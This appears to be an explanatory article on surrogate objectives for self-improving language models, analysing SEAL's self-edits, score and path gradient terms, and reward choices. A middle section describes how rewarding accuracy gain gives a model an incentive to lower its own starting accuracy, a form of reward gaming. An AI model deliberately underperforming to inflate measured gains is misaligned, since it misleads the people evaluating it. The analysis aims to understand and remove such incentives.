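# Surrogate objectives for self-improving language models: why the gain in accuracy after an update cannot simply be differentiated, and what is optimised instead

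## What does a model that trains itself try to maximise?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt. People ordinarily choose the training data and settings. In self-improvement, the model makes some of these choices. It may write exercises or notes on a document, or pick a learning rate, and then train using the result. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice by its lack of continuous human supervision. The definition allows external verifiers, reward models and teacher models, provided the loop runs automatically.

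A model that trains itself needs a standard for good training material. The natural standard is the model's accuracy on a test after it has trained on the material. This true target is hard to optimise directly, because it depends on weights that do not exist until the training has run, and because accuracy is a count of right answers and so cannot simply be differentiated. Researchers therefore optimise substitutes, called surrogate objectives or surrogates.

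### One passage, five questions

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, which serves as the running example here. The model receives a passage, such as a paragraph on the Suez Canal, and an instruction to list its implications. It might write "Ships from Europe to Asia no longer had to sail round Africa after 1869" and a dozen other sentences. Those sentences are the self-edit, which is what the model writes to change itself. (In SEAL's other experiment, the self-edit is a list of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.) The model trains on its own sentences and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The test set has 974 questions about 200 passages, and GPT-4.1 marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

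Suppose the model gets two of the five questions right before training on its sentences and three right afterwards. Its accuracy has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

The training step in the middle is supervised fine-tuning. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make each token in the text more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the canal case, this is the loss on the self-edit's sentences. Fine-tuning doesn't use the five questions, so a lower loss on the sentences doesn't guarantee more right answers.

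Fine-tuning all the weights for every trial would be wasteful, so SEAL uses low-rank adapters instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this technique, which freezes each large weight matrix, adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices, and trains only the small ones. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters do as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fall behind once the data exceed the adapter's capacity. A dozen sentences will not exceed that capacity. Adapters also leave the original weights untouched, so one can try a self-edit, test the result, discard the adapter and try another self-edit from the same starting point.

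Loss can improve while accuracy stays the same, even on a single question. Suppose a model is asked when the canal opened, and it gives "1859" a probability of 0.7 and the right answer, "1869", a probability of 0.1. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The loss on the right answer has dropped substantially, from 2.30 to 1.20, but if the model always prints its most probable answer, it still prints "1859" and its accuracy has not changed. Loss therefore reflects small changes that accuracy misses. Thinking Machines measured log loss in their supervised experiments for a related reason, which was that it gave cleaner results than sampling answers and grading them. However, people want the model to give the right answer.

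### Two loops, one inside the other

The current weights are θ and the self-edit is z. The inner update is the fine-tuning run that applies z, and it produces new weights θ′ = U(θ, z). A(θ) is the model's accuracy on the evaluation task with weights θ. In the canal case, accuracy rises from A(θ) = 0.4 to A(θ′) = 0.6.

Around the inner update runs an outer loop, whose job is to make the model write better self-edits. One round goes like this. The model samples several self-edits for a passage (five, in SEAL's passage experiments). Each goes through its own inner update from the same θ, which yields five different versions of θ′, and each version sits the same test. The outer loop then discards the five versions and changes θ itself, so that self-edits like the successful ones become more probable. The quantity it is after is the expected accuracy over sampled self-edits:

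J(θ) = E[ A(U(θ, z)) ], with z sampled from p(z | C; θ)

Here C is the passage, and a full version also averages over passages. The weights θ enter twice, first by determining which self-edits the model is likely to write and again as the starting point of the inner update.

The outer loop usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score for it (the reward), and shifts towards outputs that score well. The basic tool is the score-function gradient. Suppose each self-edit z had a fixed score r(z). The expected score is the sum of p(z; θ)·r(z) over all possible self-edits, and its gradient is the sum of r(z)·∇p(z; θ). Since ∇p = p·∇log p, that sum equals

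E[ r(z) · ∇log p(z; θ) ]

which one can estimate by sampling a few self-edits and averaging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same derivation for REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's algorithm of 1992. The appeal is that nobody has to differentiate r. It can come from a unit test, a human or a training run. In practice most methods replace r with the advantage, the output's reward minus the average reward of the outputs sampled with it, so that a below-average self-edit becomes less probable.

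The drawback of policy-gradient methods is that they get very little information from each sampled output. Thinking Machines estimates that the number of bits supervised learning gets from an example grows with the number of tokens, while a policy-gradient method gets a roughly constant number per output, regardless of length. In the outer loop, each of these signals requires a whole fine-tuning run.

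Earlier work used the same nesting. Zweiger and colleagues place SEAL in the tradition of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which they trace from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on self-referential learning to the model-agnostic meta-learning of Chelsea Finn and colleagues in 2017. In mathematics, this structure is called bilevel optimisation, in which the objective of one optimisation problem contains the result of another. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) points to the same structure in hyperparameter learning and in dataset distillation, the search for a small training set that can replace a large one.

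### Three numbers that all go by the name of "reward"

Papers in this area use "reward" for accuracy after the update, for the gain (accuracy after minus accuracy before) and for a yes-or-no verdict on whether accuracy improved. Often this does no harm. Sometimes it changes what the model learns, and the five-question case is enough to show when. Let the model start at two right answers out of five and write four self-edits for the canal passage:

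| Self-edit | Right answers after the update | Accuracy after | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Within a single passage, accuracy and gain differ by the same 0.4 in every row, so subtracting the group average from either gives the same advantages of +0.45, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.35. The verdict gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The self-edit that taught the whole passage therefore gets the same advantage as the one that taught a single fact, and the useless one gets the same advantage as the harmful one.

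When self-edits are for different passages, the one with the higher accuracy after the update may not have produced the larger gain. If the model already answers four of five questions on a second passage correctly, a self-edit that changes nothing leaves its accuracy at 0.8. That is higher than the 0.6 after self-edit b, even though b improved the model's accuracy. A method that compares raw accuracies across passages will therefore reinforce self-edits for easy passages.

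The choice of reward also matters for ReST-EM, the outer-loop method that SEAL uses, which repeatedly samples outputs and fine-tunes the model on those with positive reward. With gain or the verdict as the reward, ReST-EM keeps only a and b, but with accuracy it keeps all four, including d, which made the model worse.

Zweiger and colleagues use "reward" in more than one of these senses. In describing the passage experiment, they call the updated model's accuracy the reward, but their formal derivation uses the verdict, 1 for an improvement and 0 otherwise. In the passage experiment itself, they used another variant. They averaged each self-edit's results over three random seeds, then kept only the best of the five self-edits for each passage. In the table, this rule keeps only self-edit a. If every self-edit for a passage made the model worse, the rule would still keep the least damaging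 one.

Sundaram and colleagues explicitly maximise the gain. In their system, SOAR, a teacher copy of a model writes maths problems and a student copy trains on them for ten steps. The reward is the student's accuracy on a sample of hard problems after those steps minus its accuracy before them. When one set of weights does both jobs, the expected gain is J(θ) − A(θ), and a model can raise it by lowering A(θ), its accuracy before the update. With a separate student, the teacher's current weights don't affect the student's accuracy at the start of the round, so the teacher can't raise the gain this way.

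In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose changes to the training recipes of other language models. They also write J for the expected gain of a proposal, but they measure gain by how far validation loss (loss on text held back from training) falls relative to a fixed reference recipe, not by accuracy.

### What a surrogate replaces

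Surrogates can be sorted by the part of the true target, A(U(θ, z)), that they replace. This can be the way the reward depends on the weights, the count of right answers, the inner update, or the correct answers used to check the model's answers.

The smallest change is to ignore how the scores depend on the weights. The score-function gradient above assumed fixed scores, but in the outer loop the same self-edit applied to a different θ gives a different θ′ and perhaps a different accuracy. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as a constant when they differentiate, which is called a stop-gradient. Only the derivative is approximate, since every inner update still runs and every score is a real test result.

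Instead of counting right answers, a method can use the loss on reference answers, which changes whenever the probabilities change, as with "1869" above. Because this loss is smooth, it can have a hypergradient, the derivative of a training run's outcome with respect to something fixed before the run. *CompassPlay* (2026), a method in which a model proposes coding problems for itself, starts by defining a problem's usefulness as the drop in average loss on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions after one small training step on the proposed problem.

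Replacing the inner update saves the most money. An update in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow but manageable. In Lin and colleagues' setting, each test of a proposal means training a 486-million-parameter model from scratch. They calculate that a modest reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 such tests at about 45 GPU-hours each, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours and more than $16 million. Instead, they have a frozen language model predict the gain from records of past experiments, and they run real training only for a small selection of proposals. *CompassPlay* defines its objective using a small training step but never takes that step. It estimates the step's effect from how well two gradients align, which replaces both the count and the update.

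Difficulty is a surrogate that takes less compute than running the update. If the model solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, so two successes in eight attempts give 0.75. There is no such reward for problems that the model always or never solves. The formula includes no test of the updated model, and *CompassPlay* objects that two equally hard problems can exercise different skills.

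Finally, when there is no answer key, the model can answer each question many times and count the most common answer as correct, or it can train towards confident, low-entropy predictions. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that such signals can reinforce a model's own errors. If five of eight samples wrongly date the canal to 1859, the model is rewarded for answering 1859. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds that the damage can compound, because the same model produces both the answers and the signal that selects among them, and each update changes the answers available to the next.

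The common term "proxy reward" applies to only some of these surrogates, those that take the form of a score for each sampled output. Predicted gain, difficulty and majority vote all qualify. A stop-gradient does not, because the score used with it is the true one, and neither does a smooth loss that is differentiated directly. The term is often used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes that setting as one in which the ground-truth reward is unknown and cannot be queried, so a model fitted to human preferences takes its place. For self-edits with an answer key, the true target can be measured, though this takes a lot of compute, so anyone who doubts a proxy can check it by running some inner updates.

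"Reward-free" training uses a signal computed from the model's own outputs, with no external reward and no answer key. The name is somewhat misleading, because a reward-free method may still use a proxy reward. For example, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, introduces entropy minimisation as a reward-free objective and then describes a version in which the reduction in entropy serves as the reward for reinforcement learning.

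## Why can the gain in accuracy not simply be differentiated?

Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes a little when the weights change a little. The gain in accuracy depends on the weights through a self-edit, which is text, and an inner update, which is a whole training run. Accuracy is also a count, which some systems reduce to a yes or a no. Zweiger and colleagues say that their reward is not differentiable. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which lets a model design its own templates for self-edits, gives the same reason for not optimising the reward directly. "Not differentiable" can mean either that no useful derivative exists or that one exists but takes a lot of compute to calculate.

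### Accuracy moves in jumps

Suppose the updated model always prints its most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding. In the canal example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "1869" from 0.1 to 0.3, but the model still printed "1859". The printed answer changes only when "1869" becomes more probable than "1859", and accuracy on the question then jumps from 0 to 1. Accuracy is therefore a step function of the weights, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Averaging over more questions makes each jump smaller, but accuracy is still flat between jumps.

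If the model samples its answer instead, its expected accuracy on the question rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Over a whole test, expected accuracy is the average probability of a right answer. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so expected accuracy has an ordinary gradient even though each sampled answer is either right or wrong.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), a study of robot control, gives a small example of this. The score is 1 if θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where w is random noise from a normal distribution. With θ = 0 and a standard deviation of 1, half of the draws score 1, and a small increase in θ raises that share at a rate of 0.399 per unit. Differentiating the score draw by draw gives zero every time, so the average is zero instead of 0.399. Because the estimates are all the same, the error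 can't be detected from the sample. The other approach multiplies each score by its w and averages the products, without differentiating the score. The expected result is 0.399, the correct slope.

Suh and colleagues show why replacing the step with a very steep ramp often fails in practice, even though the ramp has a derivative almost everywhere. If the derivative equals 100 on one draw in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, but ten draws will all return 0 about 90 per cent of the time. A language model that samples almost greedily has the same problem, because its expected accuracy is smooth in theory but nearly a step in practice. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) likewise describes a trade-off in which differentiating through the draws typically gives less noisy estimates, but jumps in the reward can bias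 them.

### Text has no small changes

A self-edit is a sequence of tokens, so it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, there is no text one-thousandth of the way from "1869" to "1870". Accuracy therefore has no derivative with respect to the text. The same is true even of some numerical settings, such as the learning rate, because SEAL's model writes them out in digits.

The probability of writing each text does vary continuously with θ, which is all the score-function gradient needs. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the probabilities must be smooth in the weights, but the samples may be discrete and the score may be discontinuous.

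The disadvantage is that the gradient estimates are noisy. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that they can vary widely when the scores do, and Schulman and colleagues add that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled. The usual way to reduce the noise is to take more samples, but here every sample requires a fine-tuning run. One round of SEAL's passage experiment covers 50 passages and needs 750 inner updates, which take about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

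### A training run has a derivative, at a price

The simplest inner update is a single gradient step,

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; z)

where α is the learning rate and L is the loss on the self-edit. If θ changes slightly, θ′ changes for two reasons: the step starts from a different place, and the gradient at that place is different. The derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is therefore

I − α∇²L(θ; z)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries. Fortunately, nobody has to write it out. The calculation only needs the Hessian multiplied by a vector, which Schulman and colleagues say usually takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient.

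A longer run multiplies together one such factor per step. In its single-passage experiments, SEAL trains on one sentence at a time and goes through the list ten times, so a dozen sentences take about 120 steps. If every factor shrinks a change in some direction to 0.9 of its size, the product after 120 steps is about 0.000003, and the starting point hardly matters in that direction. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 93,000. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), which trains a model's initial weights to lower the loss after further updates, reports exploding gradients and also that the inner steps can't run in parallel.

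Memory is also a constraint. *GradMem* (2026) measured the time and memory needed to differentiate twice through attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the backward pass took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 gigabytes. A more efficient implementation reduced this to about 600 milliseconds and 30 gigabytes. The experiments used GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards.

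Still, this obstacle makes differentiation harder, not impossible. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, Kaya and Rui (2026) differentiated through two inner steps of an eight-billion-parameter model training on its own synthetic problems. However, they differentiated a loss rather than the number of correct answers, and they still had to use policy gradient to train the model to write the problems, because the problems are text.

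### A verdict adds another threshold

The yes-or-no verdict on whether accuracy improved is a step function, even if accuracy itself is smooth. Here too, sampling the answers makes the expected verdict smooth, so the score-function gradient can be applied to it. Suppose the model got two of five questions right before the update, so it needs three for a yes. If the updated model answers each question correctly with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gets a yes half of the time. At a probability of 0.6, it gets one 68 per cent of the time.

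The individual verdicts are unreliable, however. If the self-edit taught the model nothing and the probability is still 0.4, the model will get three or more right 32 per cent of the time, and so receive a yes.

So of these obstacles, only the training run is purely a matter of compute. A single text, greedy count or verdict either cannot be differentiated or has a derivative of zero, which is useless, but each has a smooth average when the model samples.

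### The gradient of J has two terms

Write the expected accuracy after the update as a sum over every self-edit the model could write:

J(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) · A(U(θ, z))

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives

∇J(θ) = Σ A(U(θ, z)) · ∇p(z; θ) + Σ p(z; θ) · ∇A(U(θ, z))

Since ∇p = p·∇log p, both sums are averages over sampled self-edits:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(U(θ, z)) · ∇log p(z; θ) ] + E[ ∇A(U(θ, z)) ]

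In the last average, z stays fixed during differentiation. Schulman and colleagues give this formula for any average in which the parameters affect both what is sampled and its score. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) covers the same general case.

The first average, the score term, makes the model more likely to write sentences about the canal that led to high accuracy, and treats the accuracy each set of sentences produced as fixed. The second, the path term, keeps the sentences fixed and measures how accuracy after training on them would change if the model had started from slightly different weights. By the chain rule, the path term contains the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ, which contains the Hessian.

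SEAL keeps the score term and drops the path term. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains weights to be a good starting point for later fine-tuning, kept only the path term when researchers first applied it to reinforcement learning. In that setting, the model's own trial runs correspond to the self-edit, since they are the data for the inner update. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived both terms and showed that MAML had left out the score term. MAML therefore trained the model to make good use of the data it happened to collect, but not to collect useful data. *MAME* (2019) makes the same criticism. According to *ES-MAML* (2019), the omission was unintentional and came from an incorrect estimate of the derivative of the update.

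Stadie and colleagues tested restoring the score term. In a gridworld with unfamiliar rules, their version learnt faster than MAML but reached a similar final level, and in a set of mazes it performed better. These environments are small, and Stadie and colleagues say it remains open whether the term helps by encouraging exploration, as they had expected. Restoring the term also adds noise, and *MAME* notes that one estimator designed for the purpose still has high variance.

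### A model with one weight

The two terms are easiest to compare in a model with a single weight θ and two possible self-edits. The strong edit adds 2 to θ and the weak edit adds 0.5. The model writes the strong edit with probability σ(θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Accuracy after the update is σ(θ′ − 3), where θ′ is the new weight.

At θ = 0 the model writes each edit half of the time. The strong edit gives an accuracy of σ(−1) = 0.269 and the weak edit σ(−2.5) = 0.076. With two options, the score term is the product of their probabilities times the difference in accuracy:

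0.5 × 0.5 × (0.269 − 0.076) ≈ 0.048

For the path term, each edit adds a fixed amount, so θ′ moves one for one with θ and only the slope of the accuracy curve matters. The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.197 after the strong edit and 0.070 after the weak one. The average is

0.5 × 0.197 + 0.5 × 0.070 ≈ 0.133

Both terms are positive, so a method that drops the path term still moves θ in the right direction, but it captures only about a quarter of the slope. That proportion depends on the numbers in the example and could be lower. If both edits added 2, the score term would be zero, because neither edit would be better than the other, while the path term would be 0.197. Without the path term, the outer loop would stop learning even though a higher θ would give better results.

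Research on models that influence their own data has found a similar problem. A credit score, for example, may change how later applicants behave. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies repeated retraining that doesn't account for this influence. Under certain conditions, retraining settles on a model that is best for the data it produces, but not necessarily best overall. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) splits the gradient into two components, one for the model's parameters and one for their effect on the data. Plain retraining omits the second component, which corresponds to the score term here, whereas SEAL omits the path term. In both cases, training can stop at a point where the full gradient isn't zero.

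Some of the changes to θ that the path term would produce are not useful. For example, training could store the answers to the five canal questions in θ, so that the model would do better on them after any self-edit. That would raise J on the training passages without making the model better at writing self-edits for new ones.

Suppose instead that the model uses greedy decoding and there is one question, which it answers correctly whenever θ′ is at least 3. At θ = 0 both edits fail and both terms are zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. Between θ = 1 and θ = 2.5 only the strong edit works, so J equals σ(θ). The path term is zero there, and the score term is the whole derivative. But J jumps from 0 to 0.73 as θ reaches 1, and the derivatives on either side do not account for the jump. The two-term formula captures all of the change in J only if accuracy is continuous in θ for every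 self-edit, which is the condition Schulman and colleagues require for the path term.

### Rewarding the gain can make the starting model worse

So far the objective has been J(θ). Now let it be the expected gain, J(θ) − A(θ).

Subtracting the model's pre-update accuracy doesn't affect the score term. That accuracy is the same whichever self-edit the model writes, so it multiplies the average of ∇log p(z; θ), which is zero because the probabilities of all self-edits add up to 1 whatever θ is. Schulman and colleagues call such a subtracted constant a baseline and recommend it for reducing noise. In the one-weight model at θ = 3, an estimate of the score term from one sampled edit has a standard deviation of about 0.135 if the reward is final accuracy and about 0.029 if it is the gain.

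The path term does change, because the slope of the starting accuracy is now subtracted from it. At θ = 3 the model starts with an accuracy of 0.5. It writes the strong edit 95 per cent of the time, which raises accuracy to 0.88, while the weak edit raises it to 0.62. An increase in θ adds little to final accuracy near the top of the curve, so the path term for J is only 0.111. The curve is steepest at the starting point, where its slope is 0.25, so the path term for the gain is 0.111 − 0.25 = −0.139.

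| | Final accuracy, θ = 0 | Final accuracy, θ = 3 | Gain, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score term | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Path term | 0.133 | 0.111 | −0.139 |
| Full gradient | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.13 |

Following the full gradient of the gain therefore lowers θ until the expected gain reaches a maximum near θ = 2.2. It rises from 0.37 to 0.42, but the model becomes less accurate both before the update (from 0.50 to 0.31) and after it (from 0.87 to 0.73).

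The same could happen with the canal passage. A model that starts with two right answers and ends with all five has a gain of 0.6. If it first forgot what it knew about the canal and then learnt four of the answers, its gain would be 0.8.

This incentive can also affect methods that don't calculate the path term. Evolution strategies, which *ES-MAML* uses, avoid the Hessian by trying slightly different weights and comparing the results. In the one-weight model, the expected gain is 0.416 at θ = 2.5 and 0.296 at θ = 3.5, so the comparison favours the lower θ.

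A stop-gradient on the reward removes the whole path term, and the incentive with it. At θ = 3 only the score term of +0.012 remains, so θ increases. But if the reward is final accuracy, the same stop-gradient removes a useful slope of 0.111. Whether dropping the path term helps or hurts therefore depends on which quantity the system rewards.

Another way to deal with the incentive is to reward final accuracy, which gives the model no credit for starting badly, but none for starting well either. A third option is to reward both initial and final accuracy. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) does this in a related setting, where a model answers a question, argues against its answer and then answers again. The reward gives a correct first answer full weight and penalises the model for abandoning it. The paper reports that training on accuracy alone increasingly produced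 exchanges in which the model gave up a correct answer and later recovered it. The model's weights do not change between the two answers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that rewarding only the end result can leave the model free to do worse at the earlier stage.

Cheong and colleagues record a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

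Normalising the gain weakens the incentive to lower the starting accuracy. In the one-weight model at θ = 3, the slope of the expected normalised gain is about +0.11, so θ would rise. But the incentive returns if lowering the starting accuracy barely reduces the final accuracy. With a final accuracy of 0.8, lowering the starting accuracy from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the normalised gain from 0.5 to 0.67.

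The cleanest solution is to use different sets of weights for the two jobs. *Credit Assignment with Meta-Policy Gradient for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rewards a policy for the difference in performance before and after a few practice moves. It holds the other networks fixed while it updates the policy, and uses only the score term. SOAR's separate teacher and student have the same effect. Within a round, the teacher's path term is exactly zero, so the score term is the teacher's full gradient.

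## What is optimised when the reward is treated as fixed?

Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed, which leaves only the score term of the gradient. They use this term to derive a simple procedure in which they sample some self-edits, test each one, and fine-tune the model on those that worked. Their experiments differ from the derivation in ways that change what the model learns.

### Fine-tuning on the successes

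The derivation starts from a loss, which is the expected reward with a minus sign:

L(θ) = −E[ r(z, τ, θ) ]

Here τ is the evaluation task (the questions about the passage), and the average runs over passages and over the self-edits the model might write for them. The reward r is the yes-or-no verdict on whether accuracy improved, and the stop-gradient ignores its dependence on θ. With N passages and M self-edits for each, the estimated gradient is

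∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σ r(z) · ∇log p(z | C; θ)

where the sum covers all NM self-edits. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each term in the sum makes every token of one self-edit more probable. A failed self-edit has a reward of zero and drops out. Apart from a constant factor, the rest is the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the successful self-edits.

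The model therefore trains on the same sentences twice. In the inner update, it trains on them without any instruction, so that it can reproduce the facts without the passage in its prompt. In the outer loop, it trains on them as the correct response to the passage and an instruction to list the passage's implications, so that it will write similar sentences about other passages.

This is ReST-EM, which Zweiger and colleagues take from Avi Singh and colleagues' work on self-training. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation. Sampling and testing the self-edits is the E-step, and fine-tuning on the successful ones is the M-step.

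If rewards really were fixed, there would be a good argument for taking many fine-tuning steps on the same samples. Let J₀ be the share of self-edits that succeed under the old weights, and p₀ the old probabilities. The M-step moves the model towards the distribution

q(z) = p₀(z) · r(z) / J₀

which is the old distribution restricted to successes. If the model used to write the four canal self-edits a, b, c and d equally often, q contains only the successful a and b, each with probability 0.5. For any new weights θ, Jensen's inequality gives

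log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(z) · log[ p(z; θ) · r(z) / q(z) ]

where J(θ) is the new success rate and the sum covers the successful self-edits. At the old weights the two sides are equal. Fine-tuning on samples from q raises the right-hand side, so given enough samples the success rate can't fall below J₀.

However, the argument holds only if r is the same before and after fine-tuning, and in SEAL it isn't. Training on a and b changes the model, and b may no longer help the changed model. Zweiger and colleagues say that fine-tuning on good self-edits "indeed optimizes" their objective with a stop-gradient on the reward. The stop-gradient matters because once the rewards can change, the guarantee that the success rate won't fall no longer holds.

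### Why old results go stale

Reinforcement learning often reuses old samples to save compute. If the new model is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to write a text, that text's score counts 1.5 times as much. This reweighting corrects for the change in how often the model writes each text, but it assumes each text would still earn the same score.

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how large the error from treating the reward as fixed can be. At θ = 0, the model wrote each edit half of the time, and the strong edit gave an accuracy of 0.269 and the weak edit 0.076. When θ rises to 1, the model writes the strong edit 73 per cent of the time. Reweighting the old accuracies by the new probabilities gives an expected accuracy of 0.22. But each edit now starts from a better weight, so the strong edit gives 0.50 and the weak edit 0.18. The real expected accuracy is 0.41, almost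 twice the estimate.

Zweiger and colleagues frame the problem as reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the model's weights as well as the passage, so the state includes both. When the model writes a self-edit, its prompt contains only the passage, because the weights are far too large to include. Results from an earlier version of the model can be stale because the weights have since changed, so SEAL samples new self-edits in every round and tests them on the current model.

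This makes each round compute-intensive, since the 750 inner updates from the previous round can't be reused. A round yields only 50 self-edits to train on, each requiring about 14 minutes of GPU time. By comparison, Zweiger and colleagues note that a reward based on human preferences usually takes one pass through a model, and simple pattern matching can be enough to check an answer to a problem with a known solution.

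Zweiger and colleagues first tried two reinforcement learning methods that are more commonly used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO limits how far an update can move the model from the version that wrote the samples. GRPO calculates each output's advantage over the others in its group, normally dividing it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They report that training with these methods was unstable but don't say why.

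Noisy rewards may have contributed. Suppose four of five self-edits give an accuracy of 0.4 and the fifth gives 0.6, a difference of one question. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the fifth self-edit gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. The advantages would be the same if the fifth gave an accuracy of 1 and the others 0, so one lucky answer can have as much influence as a perfect result.

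ReST-EM can also reward a lucky self-edit, so this can't be the whole explanation. GRPO and PPO also lower the probability of below-average outputs, whereas ReST-EM only imitates text that the model has already written. The log-probability of a text has no lower limit, so lowering it repeatedly can distort a model. This is a plausible explanation for the instability, but SEAL's experiments don't test it. In VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, co-author Jyothish Pari suggests exploring GRPO in future, so the team doesn't seem to regard the problem as fundamental.

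### Ten steps and one winner

The derivation gives the gradient at the current weights, which justifies only one small step. In the passage experiment, each round fine-tunes the model on 50 self-edits for two epochs (passes over the data) in batches of ten, which makes ten steps. After the first step the weights have changed, but the samples and their rewards still come from the old model. The experiment with training settings uses eight epochs. SEAL therefore uses some stale results within each round, although it avoids them between rounds.

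The rule that keeps only the best of the five self-edits for each passage is a larger departure. It replaces the verdict with a different reward, which a self-edit earns by scoring higher than the four others that the same model wrote for that passage. If a proportion F of the model's possible self-edits score lower than a given self-edit, that self-edit wins with probability F⁴, ignoring ties. On average, the rule therefore follows the score term for a reward of F⁴, up to a constant factor. The expected reward is 0.06 for a self-edit that beats half of the alternatives and 0.66 for one that beats 90 per cent of them.

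This reward depends only on rank, so a self-edit that wins by one question gets the same reward as one that wins by five. The average reward can't rise, because one self-edit in five always wins, however good they all are. Whether training is working therefore has to be judged from the accuracy itself.

Keeping one self-edit per passage does have the advantage of giving every passage the same weight. With the verdict, a passage with four successful self-edits contributes four times as many training examples as a passage with one, so easy passages could dominate the training. The rule also doesn't require knowing the model's accuracy before the update.

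### The best score is partly luck

With about five questions and three random seeds, each self-edit receives about 15 marks of right or wrong.

Suppose that all five self-edits for a passage are equally good, that each gives the model a true accuracy of 0.40, and that the 15 marks are independent. The measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 15) ≈ 0.126

The highest of five such measurements is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so it overstates the winning self-edit's accuracy by about 0.15. The winner's measured accuracy is 0.55, but it is no better than the four self-edits that the rule discards, so training on it gives the model no information about how to write a useful one.

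The real error may be larger, because the three runs use the same five questions. If all three runs always produced the same marks, each self-edit would in effect have only five marks, and the winner's score would be about 0.25 too high. More seeds help average out the randomness in fine-tuning, but only more questions can reduce the error that comes from which facts the test covers.

Selection works better when the self-edits differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10, with 15 independent marks as before, the winner's measured accuracy will be about 0.19 above that of the average self-edit, and its true accuracy will be about 0.07 above. With perfect measurement the winner would be 0.12 better, so noisy selection achieves about 60 per cent of the possible improvement. Measurement errors also vary from passage to passage, while the features that make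 self-edits useful recur, so some of the errors cancel over 50 passages.

The rule is biased towards unpredictable self-edits, and this error doesn't cancel. If two kinds of self-edit have the same average accuracy but one gives more variable results, the variable kind will come first more often, so the rule will reinforce it.

Selection error slows or misdirects learning, but it does not inflate the final accuracies that Zweiger and colleagues report, because those come from different passages and from self-edits that were not first selected by score. Testing the selected self-edits again on new questions would give an unbiased estimate of how good they are, but it would not recover a better self-edit that the first test had rejected.

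### Results on passages

The passage experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model can understand these passages when they are in its prompt, but it can't reliably answer questions about them from memory. The test passages don't appear in the outer loop's training data, although some of the topics overlap.

In the main test, the model trains on one passage at a time, together with the self-edit for it. In a second test, it trains on all 200 passages in a single run, with five self-edits for each. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly:

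| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
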